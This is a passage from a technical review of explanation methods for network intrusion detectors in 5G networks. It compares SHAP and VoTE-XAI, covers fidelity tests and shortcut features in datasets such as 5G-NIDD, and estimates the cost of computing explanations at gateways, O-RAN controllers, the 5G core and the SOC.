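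The model's text scored 0.99 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, against 100 reference explanations written by the researchers. This shows that the model has learned the expected wording. But the score would barely change if "high" were swapped for "low" in a long sentence, and BERTScore does not compare the text with the detector's behaviour.

Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, also generate advice on how to respond. Their system describes the five most anomalous features using a dictionary that links each feature to a security meaning, such as "Small uniform sizes indicate flood". It then retrieves passages from official security guidance, and a language model writes a report that cites them. The citations are an improvement because an analyst can look them up. However, the advice depends on the detector's label, and Islam and Saha merged several kinds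 of attack to make two datasets compatible. In one dataset, reconnaissance and software exploits count as distributed denial of service, so an analyst investigating a port scan could receive a well-referenced report on how to stop a flood. Their scheme also calls for a fully automated response when the detector's confidence is 0.95 or higher, which would begin before anyone could read the report and notice the error.

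Sheikhi and colleagues similarly suggest converting rules automatically into firewall policies, but a later study gives a reason for caution. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had language models write Snort and Suricata detection rules from descriptions of known vulnerabilities and asked ten experts to review them. The rules were usually correct in form, but the experts considered them only partly fit to deploy because they were too general, and 12 percent contained invented logic. Models with at least 70 billion parameters consistently wrote valid rules, while those with 4 billion or fewer were mostly useless. The experts preferred to use the models for drafts and checks.

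*C-RE-ACT* (Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles et al., 2026) describes the system closest to a mobile operator's needs, which explains an incident rather than a detector's decision. The work uses an open radio access network, in which the parts of a base station can come from different suppliers. When performance drops, staff in the network operations centre must decide whether to send the case to maintenance or to the SOC. The system builds a graph of which measurements appear to have affected which others, and a language model writes a report with the suspected component, the chain of evidence and the checks to run next. Every statement in the report must be supported by a measurement or a link in the graph.

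In 280 experiments on a physical testbed, with packet loss or delay added on four links, the reports identified the type of problem 90 percent of the time and its location 96 percent of the time. The experiments also show that a small model can interpret structured evidence poorly. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which ExAI5G also uses, answered only 38 percent of questions about the graph correctly when it received the graph as text, but 92 percent when a separate neural network encoded the graph for it.

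All 280 experiments simulated attacks. Salvat Lozano and colleagues have not yet tested the system on harmless faults that look like attacks, such as congestion or a bad software update. They leave staff to decide whether a problem should go to maintenance or the security operations center (SOC).

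## How can an explanation be checked, and what have the checks found?

An explanation can misdescribe the detector, for example by attributing an alert to the packet rate when the number of ports caused it. It can also correctly describe a detector that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose an engineer records every attack on a test network in one afternoon and includes the time of day among the features. The detector may learn that afternoon traffic is malicious, and a correct explanation of its alerts would name the time of day. An analyst could not act on that explanation, but the engineer would learn from it that the detector needs retraining.

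An engineer needs only the detector and some flows to check whether an explanation matches the detector. Checking whether the detector has learned the attack requires knowing what each feature measures and how the researchers recorded the training traffic.

### Deletion tests

A common check of fidelity is the deletion test. An engineer resets the features that the explanation ranks highest to their normal values, runs the detector again and measures how far the score falls. For the temperature sensor with an anomaly score of 0.80, resetting the packet rate lowers the score to 0.12, and resetting the number of ports lowers it to 0.30. The drops of 0.68 and 0.50 are in the same order as the SHAP values of 0.48 and 0.30, so the explanation passes. With many features, researchers can compute the correlation between the attributions $\phi_i$ and the drops:

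$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{corr}_i\big(\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x^{(i)})\big)$$

where $f$ is the detector, $x$ is the flagged flow and $x^{(i)}$ is the same flow with feature $i$ reset. A score near 1 means that the highest-ranked features are the ones the detector depends on most.

The result of a deletion test depends on the replacement values, just as SHAP depends on its background data. With a busy gateway's normal values as replacements, resetting the packet rate does not change the score, and resetting the ports lowers it by 0.50. These changes match the SHAP values computed with gateway background data, so the gateway explanation passes a deletion test that uses gateway values. The test cannot show which comparison suits the alert.

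Resetting features can also create flows that cannot exist, such as one whose rate contradicts its packet count and duration. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied explanation methods that query a detector with such flows. They wrote down rules that valid flows obey, for example that the largest packet is at least as big as the average one, or that a flow without TCP has no TCP flags. They then proved that if two detectors give the same answers for every valid flow, a method that queries only valid flows must give both detectors the same explanation. If the method queries even one invalid flow and the explanation depends on the answer, the two explanations can differ. The same holds for a deletion test.

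To see how much this matters in practice, they ran four methods on four general intrusion datasets, none of them from 5G. Each method ran once in its ordinary form and once in a protocol-aware form, which either repairs altered flows to fit the rules or compares the alert with a more realistic reference. These are the average fidelity scores for a neural network:

| Method | Ordinary form | Protocol-aware form |
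|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a neural network with its activity for a reference input. It swapped ranks with Integrated Gradients when the flows that the methods could query changed, so an engineer using this test to choose between the two would get a different answer depending on those flows. LIME did worst in both forms of the test, and its score changed sign in five of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, including all four with the neural network.

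The drop in LIME's score does not show that following the rules made LIME worse, because the test replaces features with their averages, which can break the same rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, leaving that to future work. They also ran a more convincing test with a known answer, in which they altered flows and checked whether LIME found the altered features. Ordinary LIME ranked an altered feature first 6.4 percent of the time, and the protocol-aware version did so 15.2 percent of the time. The protocol-aware version is clearly better, but it still misses about five times in six. Their paper leaves out the data splits and random seeds needed for an exact rerun.

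Another way to check an explanation is to remove the features it ranks as unimportant and retrain the detector. D'Ambrosio, Nascita and colleagues did this in *Trustworthy Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoMT* with two neural networks that detect attacks on medical devices. One was a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, and the other a recurrent network, which reads packets in order. Both read the first ten packets of a connection, and SHAP attributed most of the decision to the early ones. When the researchers retrained the networks on five packets, the convolutional network's F1 score fell only from 91.6 to 91.4 percent and the recurrent network's from 91.3 to 91.2.

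The retraining result confirms that five packets contain enough information to detect the attacks, but not that the original networks ignored the other five. SHAP assigned the ninth packet a noticeable share of the importance in the convolutional network, yet the retrained network detected the attacks without it, presumably by using the same information from elsewhere in the input. Retraining therefore tests whether the selected data are sufficient more than whether the explanation is accurate.

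### Repeated runs and rival methods

An explanation should not change when an engineer runs the same method twice on the same alert. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of features that both runs listed by the number that either run listed. Ordinary LIME scored 1.0 in six of the 12 settings. In those six settings, the protocol-aware form of LIME scored between 0.39 and 0.86, with an average of 0.575. For lists of five features, that average falls between three shared features (0.43) and four (0.67). Ordinary LIME's perfect scores depended on how it sampled its altered flows.

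High repeatability is also easy to achieve without explaining alerts correctly. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored 1.0 on both forms of repeatability because the versions tested contain no randomness. A program that attributed every alert to the packet rate would score 1.0 too.

Explanation methods often disagree. El-Mahmoud and colleagues combined models with explanation methods and compared 66 pairs of these combinations on each dataset. The average rank correlation between the feature lists was only 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Part of the disagreement comes from the models, which may rely on different features. But on one dataset, the correlation was −0.14 even though LIME and SHAP were explaining the same neural network.

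Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found similar disagreement when they ran nine methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images. They found that methods that work backwards through a neural network, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP did. However, SHAP performed best in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' deletion test. The two studies used different data and tests, so neither settles which method a mobile operator should use. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that attackers can manipulate explanations.

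Two equally accurate detectors can also base the same verdict on different inputs. D'Ambrosio and colleagues compared the ten most important of the 60 inputs (six features for each of ten packets) in their two networks. The lists shared about 50 to 60 percent of their entries, compared with about 17 percent for random lists, so the networks had clearly learned some of the same things. The overlap was far smaller for spoofing attacks, which were rare in the training data. An analyst who reads an explanation of a spoofing alert probably learns more about the network that raised it than about spoofing.

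### SHAP and VoTE-XAI on 268 alerts

The most relevant comparison for 5G is by Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, who explained 268 correct alerts with both SHAP and VoTE-XAI, the method that proves which feature values force a verdict. The alerts came from an XGBoost detector on each of the three public datasets. To measure sparsity, they counted the features to which SHAP gave a positive share and the features in one minimal VoTE-XAI explanation.

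| Dataset | Alerts explained | Features available | Features named by SHAP | Features named by VoTE-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 88 | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 80 | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 100 | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

VoTE-XAI gives shorter explanations than SHAP on all three datasets, but the way of counting favours it. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every feature with a positive SHAP share to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. Many of those 20 to 25 shares may be tiny, and most SHAP displays show an analyst only the top few features. An engineer can also shorten a SHAP list without invalidating it, while a minimal explanation loses its guarantee if even one feature is removed. On the MSA data, an analyst would have to read 27 to 41 signalling fields, which is too many for either method to help much.

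SHAP values also varied widely within one attack type. For SYN floods, which open connections without completing them, the SHAP value of the mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. (Values can exceed 1 because SHAP here explains the model's raw score, before it is converted to a probability.) In the MSA data, a feature often had a value of zero for one alert and a substantial value for another alert of the same attack. Logical explanations were much more consistent. The source's time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one, appeared in every logical explanation for seven of the eight attacks in 5G-NIDD.

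The two measures of stability are not equivalent, however. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani tracked the size of each feature's share in SHAP, but only whether a feature appeared in the logical explanations, which have no sizes. The variation in SHAP is also not random, since the version for trees always gives the same result for the same flow. Flows from one attack can differ, so their shares may differ for good reason.

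A stable explanation can also be uninformative. On the PFCP data, the four attacks had almost the same logical explanations, and Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani found no feature specific to any of them. An analyst would get nearly the same list for a flood of session deletions, which disconnects customers, as for a flood of new sessions, which exhausts the equipment.

### Does a share of zero mean that SHAP is wrong?

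Several features that appear in more than 80 percent of the logical explanations have SHAP values of almost zero. The destination's time-to-live is in 83 to 99 percent of the logical explanations for several attacks in the 5G-NIDD dataset, but its average SHAP value is zero for most of them. Total bytes appears in about 92 percent of the explanations for SYN scans, and its SHAP value is also about zero. The two methods disagree mainly about features like these, since VoTE-XAI missed none of SHAP's top features.

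Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that SHAP can overlook features that matter for security. But they also describe SHAP and VoTE-XAI as having different purposes. SHAP estimates how much each feature influenced the score, while VoTE-XAI finds which values are enough to justify the verdict, so both can be right even when their explanations differ. Suppose a detector flags any flow above 100 packets per second unless the replies arrive with a time-to-live below 10, and no reply on this network ever does. SHAP replaces the time-to-live with values from real flows, which never changes the score, so it assigns the feature zero influence. VoTE-XAI has to consider every possible value, and a value of 5 would cancel the alert, so the time-to-live must stay in the explanation.

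How often a feature appears in logical explanations is also a poor measure of its influence. A detector might raise an alert if the packet rate is high, or if the flow reaches many ports and shows at least one of five lesser signs. A flow with all seven properties then has six minimal explanations, which are the packet rate alone and the port count paired with each lesser sign. The port count appears in 83 percent of them and the packet rate in 17 percent. Measured against a flow with none of the properties, however, the Shapley values are 0.52 for the packet rate, 0.36 for the port count and 0.02 for each lesser sign. The port count appears more often only because it can pair with any of the five lesser signs.

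One result in the 5G-NIDD data looks like a case of impossible values. The feature ECO, which marks a flow as a ping request, appears in 92 percent of the logical explanations for slow-rate attacks and 96 percent of those for HTTP floods, although neither attack uses pings. It appears in at most about 10 percent of those for the ICMP flood, which consists of pings. The logical explanations may include ECO because its value is zero. The detector might change its verdict on a web connection that was also a ping, so the proof has to exclude that combination, even though analysts don't need to know about it. This explanation seems more likely than Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's interpretation that ECO is a critical indicator of slow-rate attacks that SHAP underestimates.

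The SYN-ACK time, the delay before a server answers a connection request, gives a better argument for VoTE-XAI. Security researchers already use it to recognise scans and floods, and VoTE-XAI often included it in explanations where SHAP gave it almost no importance. However, a feature that experts find plausible may still have had little effect on this particular detector.

SHAP's background data could also explain some of the zeros. If SHAP used the training data as its background, 61 percent of that background was attack traffic, so a value that most attacks share would count as ordinary and receive little weight in the explanation. An engineer could settle this by replacing the destination's time-to-live with values from harmless flows of the same kind and rerunning the detector. If the alerts remained, SHAP's zeros would be right for real traffic. Until someone does this, the comparison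 shows that the methods measure different things, not that SHAP is wrong.

SHAP values and minimal explanations suit different tasks. A SHAP value helps an analyst decide what to look at first, while a minimal explanation can help an engineer find out whether an alert would still be raised if the other features changed.

### The 37 false alerts

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani hoped analysts could recognise false alerts on 5G-NIDD by the features missing from their explanations. The logical explanations of the 37 false alerts lacked, among other features, the destination's time-to-live, the number of hops and the SYN-ACK time, which accompany real UDP floods.

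Part of this pattern is odd, because UDP has no connection set-up and so a UDP flow has no SYN-ACK time to measure. When SYN-ACK time appears in the explanation of a UDP flood, it can only represent an empty value, and again it may be there to exclude a combination that cannot occur. Telling an analyst to look for connection set-up in a UDP flood would be confusing.

The sample is also small, with only 11 alerts explained for each attack type on this dataset. Even if all 11 UDP floods showed the pattern, as many as 24 percent of real UDP flood alerts could lack it (at 95 percent confidence). An analyst who gave lower priority to every alert without the pattern could delay investigating many real attacks.

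### Explanations that describe the recording

An explanation that accurately reflects how the detector works can reveal a shortcut, a feature that separates attacks from harmless traffic in the training data for reasons unrelated to the attack. For example, in ExAI5G, which turns a Transformer's verdicts into rules and sentences, the feature with the highest average attribution was `frame.time_relative`. Sheikhi and colleagues define it as the time since the first capture, which is how long the recording had been running when the packet arrived.

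Another strong feature was `tcp.stream`, which identifies each TCP connection. The feature names come from Wireshark, a program for examining recorded traffic, which numbers connections in order of appearance. One published explanation of a denial-of-service alert cites connection number 598,269 and a time of 812 seconds. The text generated by Gemma 3, one of the language models used to write the explanations, treats the large number as a sign of many connections. A flood does raise the count, but a harmless meter reading that arrived just after it would have an equally high number. The published harmless record has the number 94.

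Sheikhi and colleagues write that the ranking matches domain knowledge, because unusual timing and data volume are signs of an intrusion. That reasoning would be fair for the gap between packets, which is a separate feature in their data. But the time since the recording began depends on when someone started the recording. On a monitor that had been running for a month, this value would be about 2.6 million seconds for both attacks and harmless traffic.

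The test scores could not have exposed the problem. The test set contains almost exactly a tenth of each attack type's records, so the researchers probably drew it at random from the same recordings as the training set. The test attacks would then have occurred at the same times as the training attacks. Integrated Gradients exposed the shortcut, but its output was misinterpreted.

### What "Seq" and "Offset" measure

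The same thing may have happened with 5G-NIDD, one of the field's main datasets. The feature Seq had the highest SHAP value across the attack types in Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's study, averaging 3.1 to 4.3, and appeared in every logical explanation except some for UDP scans. Offset was close behind and appeared in nearly all the explanations. The researchers note that the dataset's documentation did not fully explain its features, so they had to work out the meanings. They define Seq as the flow sequence number and Offset as the fragmentation offset in the IP header, which shows where a piece of a split packet belongs.

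The flow files come from Argus, a program that turns packets into flow records, and the feature names match the columns printed by its companion program, ra. The manual for ra, Argus' *RA(1)* (2007), gives different meanings. It defines offset as the "record byte offset in file or stream", the position of the flow's record in the file, and seq as the "argus sequence number". Fragmentation has its own search keywords. Debian's newer copy of the manual has the same definitions, so the published definition of Offset is almost certainly wrong.

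The sequence number also describes the file. Three years before 5G-NIDD was recorded, Giampaolo Bovenzi, who was modelling network traffic, asked about the number on the Argus mailing list. Carter (2019), a developer at QoSient, the company behind Argus, replied in *Attribute clarification* that the program gives each record a steadily rising number so that users can notice missing data. Bovenzi concluded that the number introduces a bias and that traffic models should leave it out. Carter thought that the distance between records might contain some information, but that it depended mostly on factors such as the traffic mix and the program's settings.

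The recording schedule shows how these positions could reveal the attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues recorded each flood in its own 30-minute session. At the first base station, the attacker started after five minutes and stopped ten minutes later, while harmless traffic ran throughout. The records at the beginning and end of the file are therefore harmless, and the attack records are in the middle. A decision tree can separate out the middle with only two cutoffs on position. Because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani split the flows at random, the test flows lie among the training flows in the same files, and the same two cutoffs work on them.

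This mechanism is likely, but nobody has yet shown how much it contributes to the detector's score of over 99 percent. Floods are easy to detect by other means, so the score might remain high without Seq and Offset, but the explanations would change. At present, an analyst who read "Offset" as fragmentation would search the traffic for split packets and find nothing relevant.

The same concern applies to the review of false alerts, since Offset is among the features that SHAP highlighted for the 37 flows and Seq appears often in the logical explanations. Some of those flows may be harmless bursts that resemble a flood, as Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest, but others may be ordinary flows whose records happened to fall in the middle of an attack session. Checking their positions in the original files would show which.

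Similar doubts apply to the other two datasets. On the PFCP data, the source and destination addresses are among the features with the highest SHAP values. In an emulated core, an address can identify the attacking program, which is why Manca and colleagues removed addresses before training their detectors. On the signalling data, fields that identify the network are prominent for many attacks. These fields could be evidence of a fake base station or simply identify the researchers' equipment.

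Other work on 5G-NIDD has not avoided the problem. *Network Attack Traffic Detection With Hybrid Quantum-Enhanced Convolution Neural Network* (2025) describes a detector that uses 28 features, including Offset, chosen by correlation and expert judgement. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026) ranks features by their statistical link to the attack label and splits the flows at random within each class. The ranking favours shortcuts because they are strongly linked to the label. The random split cannot reveal them.

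### Audits of intrusion datasets

Researchers have looked for such faults in other detectors. In 2022, Arthur Jacobs and colleagues published Trustee, a program that, like ExAI5G, trains a small decision tree to imitate a black box. They used the trees to examine published network security models and reported that several relied on shortcuts or on peculiarities of their training data. They treated a high-fidelity tree as a reason to inspect the model, not to trust it as Sheikhi and colleagues did with ExAI5G.

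Later audits have measured the effect of shortcuts directly, by training detectors with and without suspicious features. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined 3.6 million flows from a recent IoT dataset. A single machine produced 99.5 percent of the attack flows, excluding one type of attack that redirects traffic through other devices. The dataset also records each type of attack in a separate period. Roy and Minu trained several models on four sets of features and tested them on recordings kept out of training. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attack and harmless traffic.

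| Features | LightGBM | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps (75) | 88.4% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| The same without host addresses (69) | 88.1% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Traffic behaviour only (55) | 92.6% | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.3% | 84.1% | 90.6% |

Adding timestamps to the input gave LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees, an almost perfect score. Its recall on ARP spoofing, an attack that is hard to detect, rose from 36 to 99.5 percent, although a timestamp contains no information about how the attack works. Decision trees can isolate the hours in which an attack took place. The linear model gained nothing because it cannot do this. The neural network got worse, mainly because its recall on denial-of-service attacks became erratic between training runs.

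Testing on separate recordings did not expose this shortcut because all the recordings of one attack type came from the same period, so timestamps were as revealing in the test recordings as in training. An engineer therefore has to remove timestamps as well as hold out recordings. Removing addresses alone changed the scores by no more than about half a percentage point. The larger gain came from also removing port numbers and application details. Differences of a few points in this table are uncertain because scores for several set-ups varied by about eight points between runs.

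The audit also found that the detectors missed most DNS beaconing, in which a hijacked device sends small, regular queries to its controller. With 75 features, three of the four models caught 28 percent of these flows. With only behavioural features, none of the four caught any. Roy and Minu attribute the 28 percent to memorising the attacker's address. They may be right, but the smaller feature set also lacks ports and application fields, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the address. Roy and Minu suggest analysing many flows together, because one small query looks like any other.

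Random splitting raised LightGBM's recall by up to 14 percentage points, because flows from one recording ended up in both the training and the test data. With behaviour features alone, however, precision fell from 87 to 73 percent and macro-F1 also fell. Random splits therefore do not always inflate a detector's scores, but these scores are a poor guide to its performance on a new network.

Shortcuts are probably common in recordings that researchers make by hand. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) identifies them in two more public datasets, including CICIDS-2017, which is still a standard test. It attributes them to the low diversity of such recordings, in which fragile features hardly vary and so become the main clue to the attack. An earlier detector it discusses used relative time as a feature, much like ExAI5G.

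Explanation methods can list features that may be shortcuts, but they cannot identify which ones are. For example, trees that rely on Seq get the same kind of explanation as trees that rely on packet size. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) notes that, in earlier work on images and text, researchers who use explanations to find misleading features combine them with knowledge of the subject. For network traffic, that includes knowing what the software that built the flows writes in each column.

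The next test for 5G-NIDD could be to retrain the XGBoost detector without Seq, Offset and the start time, and with whole recording sessions held out of training. Because the dataset has only one or two sessions for each attack, an engineer may need to hold out a whole base station instead. The detector's score and new explanations would then show how much it had learned about the attacks.

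## Where in a 5G network can explanations be produced, and at what cost?

A mobile operator could compute explanations almost anywhere in its network. SHAP takes only about 0.03 seconds to explain an alert from a tree model. Explaining alerts from deep networks takes more computing, and the published timings are hard to compare. Location matters mainly because it determines which data the detector can use, how soon something acts on the alert and who reads the explanation.

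| Place | Data available | Time before someone or something acts | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device or gateway | Traffic of one device or one site | Depends on the site | A technician, or nobody |
| Radio network controller | Signalling messages and radio measurements | 10 milliseconds to 1 second, longer for planning | Another program |
| 5G core | Control messages, reports from core functions, flow statistics | Seconds to minutes | An engineer who knows the core |
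| Central SOC | Alerts and logs from the other three | Minutes to hours | An analyst |

Only the times for the radio controller come from a technical specification. The others are rough estimates.

### At the device or gateway

Most sensors lack the computing power to run a detector, so a gateway is a more realistic place for one. A gateway also has good background data, because its records show what is normal for the devices at that site.

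A gateway would have to send each explanation to the SOC, where analysts read the alerts. This takes little bandwidth, since the names, values and attribution shares of five features fit in a few hundred bytes. The bigger problem is that an intruder who takes over the gateway controls the explanation as well as the alert.

### In the radio network controller

An open radio access network (O-RAN) separates the software that controls base stations from the equipment that carries the traffic, and runs that software on two controllers. The near-real-time controller hosts small programs called xApps, and its control loop of measuring, deciding and adjusting takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The non-real-time controller handles work that can wait longer than a second, such as training models. No analyst can read an explanation within the faster loop, so the explanation has to be used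 by another program or read by a person later.

In *6G-XSec*, Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built a detector for the near-real-time controller. Standard reports from base stations mainly cover performance, so the team extended the software to report every signalling message along with the device's identifiers, encryption settings and reason for connecting. An autoencoder learned normal message sequences from over 100 sessions by phones and emulated devices. When the autoencoder flags a sequence, a second xApp passes it to a language model, which judges whether it is an attack, explains why and lists the three most likely attacks.

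The autoencoder detected every sequence from five kinds of attack. Wen and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1 percent of the training data, but in cross-validation it flagged 6.8 percent of harmless sequences it had not been trained on. They attribute the false positives to unusual message orders and radio interference.

GPT-4o analysed four of the five attacks correctly. Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet each analysed three correctly, and Copilot one. Newer models would probably do better, but one attack is hard for any model because it extracts a phone's identity with messages that follow the standard. Only Claude 3 Sonnet recognised it.

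Wen and colleagues checked the explanations themselves, so the results don't show whether an analyst would find them useful. All five models also recognised two harmless sequences, but two is too few to show that they do so reliably. The detector is there so that the network doesn't have to run a language model on every sequence. If it wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of 10 million harmless sequences a day, it would still send the language model about 680,000 a day, or nearly eight a second.

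The controller's position also limits what the detector can catch. A fake base station that communicates directly with phones never sends its messages through the mobile operator's equipment. The phone app that Mubasshir and colleagues built is better placed to detect it.

Basaran and Dressler (2025) designed the explanations in *XAInomaly* for a program to use. Their detector is a small autoencoder that also learns from a few labelled anomalies. They tested it on 10,000 measurements of signal strength, interference and similar features from devices in cars, on trains and carried on foot, so the anomalies are radio problems such as weak coverage, not attacks. The detector's recall, averaged over normal and anomalous samples, was 80 percent with 100 labelled samples and 91 percent with all the labelled samples.

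Basaran and Dressler considered Kernel SHAP too slow for the control loop, so they trained a second neural network to output the feature shares directly. During training, this network learns how the detector's score changes when features are missing. It can then explain a new alert in a single pass. The method, fastSHAP-C, picked the same most important feature as slower methods in over 80 percent of cases. Basaran and Dressler warn that it can misjudge inputs far from the training data, and they suggest using Kernel SHAP on especially suspicious samples. This weakness matters because alerts tend to come from such inputs.

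When the detector flags a device, another xApp decides whether to move the device to a neighbouring cell, based partly on a "confidence score" from fastSHAP-C. The score is the average gap between the detector's output and the sum of the feature shares. The shares can sum exactly to the output even when the alert is false, so the score cannot show how reliable the detection is, although Basaran and Dressler intend it to. They report no test with people.

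People could still read such explanations afterwards. *Explainable AI for autonomous management in 5G/6G networks* (Fentazi and Ksentini, 2025) outlines research on explanations that would let staff audit corrections a network has made by itself. The paper covers network management in general, not intrusion detection.

### In the 5G core

The core handles signalling from the whole network, and the 5G standards include a network data analytics function (NWDAF) to analyse it. The NWDAF can collect data and statistics from all other authorised core functions without a dedicated link to each (*Towards Supporting Intelligence in 5G/6G Core Networks*, 2022). The prototype in *An NWDAF Approach to 5G Core Network Signaling Traffic* (2022) used such data from an emulated core to group similar exchanges between functions.

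An NWDAF could add evidence that a list of packet statistics lacks. For example, if an attacker posing as an SMF deleted customers' sessions, the UPF could report deletions that the real SMF never requested, and an engineer could check that mismatch directly. But the NWDAF depends on accurate reports, so an intruder who controlled the UPF could hide the deletions.

Some IoT devices send small readings inside signalling messages without using the internet protocol (IP), so a flow monitor on N3 would miss these readings. In *AI/ML-Based IDS as 5G Core Network Function in the Control Plane*, Le, Ait Salem and colleagues built a detector into the core to inspect both IP and non-IP IoT traffic, which it gets through the function that manages device registration and movement. The same group's *5G-IoT-IDS* uses only functions that the standards already define, which should make it easier to add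 to an existing core.

*5GCIDS* (Radoglou-Grammatikis, Nakas and colleagues, 2023) presents an explainable detector for attacks on the N4 link between the SMF and the UPF. The detector uses general flow statistics, along with PFCP statistics from a custom program. It explains individual alerts and the model as a whole with the fast version of SHAP for decision trees.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *PASD-5GC* that the best of the 5GCIDS models, a decision tree, had an accuracy of 64.1 percent. This is probably its accuracy at naming the type of attack, since Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani reached 99.9 percent on the same dataset when they only separated attacks from harmless traffic. With five equally common classes, guessing would score 20 percent, but more than a third of the model's verdicts were still wrong. An engineer could therefore receive a detailed explanation of the wrong attack,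 such as a flood of new sessions when the real attack was a flood of session deletions. No published study seems to have tested these explanations with engineers or analysts.

Li and colleagues argue that such detectors miss the order of messages. Their model examines the messages of a session as a sequence and improves accuracy by up to 34 percent over existing methods. An explanation of its output would need to identify the message that arrived at the wrong moment, which a ranking of flow features cannot do.

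Explanation speed matters less in the core because the data arrive slowly. A flow becomes a row of features only when it ends or reaches a time limit. Amponis and colleagues used a limit of 120 seconds for the general statistics and several between 45 and 240 seconds for the PFCP statistics. Saving 0.03 seconds on the explanation makes no practical difference after a wait of up to two minutes.

### In the central SOC

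The SOC receives an alert last but can compare it with the most information, including logs from other systems. Its software can wait until an analyst opens the alert before computing an explanation, so it can use slower methods. It needs the exact version of the detector that raised the alert and, for SHAP, the matching background data. If a gateway has updated its model since the alert and the SOC uses the new version, it would be explaining the decision of a different detector.

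### Time per alert

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used a virtual machine with a laptop processor to time explanations for 3,600 alerts from their XGBoost detectors. They timed the fast tree version of SHAP and, for VoTE-XAI, both finding one minimal explanation and finding all of them.

| Dataset | Features | SHAP | One VoTE-XAI explanation | All VoTE-XAI explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 0.032 s | 0.002 s | 0.5–9 s per alert |
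| MSA | 478 | 0.034 s | 0.0017 s | About 17 hours per attack class |
| PFCP | 83 | 0.030 s | 0.001 s | 0.6–1.8 s per alert |

SHAP took almost the same time with 478 features as with 83, so a fixed start-up time may account for much of the 0.03 seconds. If so, explaining alerts in batches would be faster. A single VoTE-XAI explanation would fit into even the shortest O-RAN control loop, but a 0.03-second SHAP explanation would be too slow for loops at the 10-millisecond end of the range.

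Finding all the minimal explanations for an alert on 5G-NIDD takes at most nine seconds, which is practical for an analyst investigating a single alert. It is impractical on the MSA data, for which Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani limited their other analyses to one hour.

No timing for SHAP on a deep network is directly comparable with these. Basaran and Dressler report total running times for their autoencoders, but not the number of samples explained. Kernel SHAP took 320 seconds, an earlier fast method took 48, and fastSHAP-C on their new detector took 22. If they explained all 10,000 samples, Kernel SHAP took 0.032 seconds per sample and fastSHAP-C 0.002. If they explained 1,000, each took ten times as long per sample.

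Their headline improvement of 34 percent comes from using a smaller detector. It compares fastSHAP-C on their older autoencoder (34 seconds) with fastSHAP-C on the new one, which has about a quarter as many parameters. The running times also leave out the training of the explanation network, which an engineer would probably have to repeat whenever the detector changed.

Sheikhi and colleagues report that ExAI5G's Transformer classifies a flow in a median of 2.48 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. This time excludes the explanation. Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, each of which might take about three times as long as a classification. Run one after another, they would take between 0.15 and 2.2 seconds. The language model then needs more time to write its bullet points.

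Kernel SHAP could be much slower on the same Transformer. If it tries 2,000 combinations of features and fills in the missing ones from 100 background rows, explaining one alert takes 200,000 classifications, or more than eight minutes at 2.48 milliseconds each. Processing many rows at once would shorten this considerably, especially on a graphics processor, but an engineer should measure the actual time before promising real-time explanations.

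### Ten million flows and a flood

At 0.032 seconds per flow, one machine would need 320,000 seconds, or about 3.7 days, to explain all 10 million flows from one day in the imaginary network. Four machines could keep up, but they would use almost all their time explaining harmless flows that nobody had questioned.

Explaining only the day's 3,961 alerts would take about two minutes with SHAP, or eight seconds with one VoTE-XAI explanation per alert. Finding every minimal explanation would take between 33 minutes and 10 hours. Analysts spending five minutes on each alert would need far longer than any of these methods, and over 9,000 times as long as SHAP.

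If a botnet flood raised a million alerts in ten minutes, SHAP would need almost nine hours to explain them on one machine, and keeping pace would take about 53 machines. Computing one VoTE-XAI explanation per alert would take 33 minutes on one machine, and four machines could keep pace. Finding every minimal explanation would take one machine between 6 and 104 days.

Buying more machines would not help much, because nobody can read a million explanations. The SOC's software could instead group the alerts and explain a sample. A hundred SHAP explanations take about three seconds and would probably be enough to recognise the flood.

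A sample may miss a quieter attack among the flood's alerts. In one part of the data that Manca and colleagues used, a PFCP flood accounts for 1,026 entries and a session-deletion attack for 13. A random sample of 100 from those two attacks would contain no session-deletion entries about 27 percent of the time. Sorting the alerts by message type and then sampling from each type would avoid this.

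### Learning without sharing traffic

Some detectors are trained on data that no single organisation holds. In federated learning, each participant, such as a gateway or a company, trains a copy of the model on its own traffic and sends only the model's updated parameters to a server. The most common method, federated averaging, combines them in proportion to the amount of data behind each copy:

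$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

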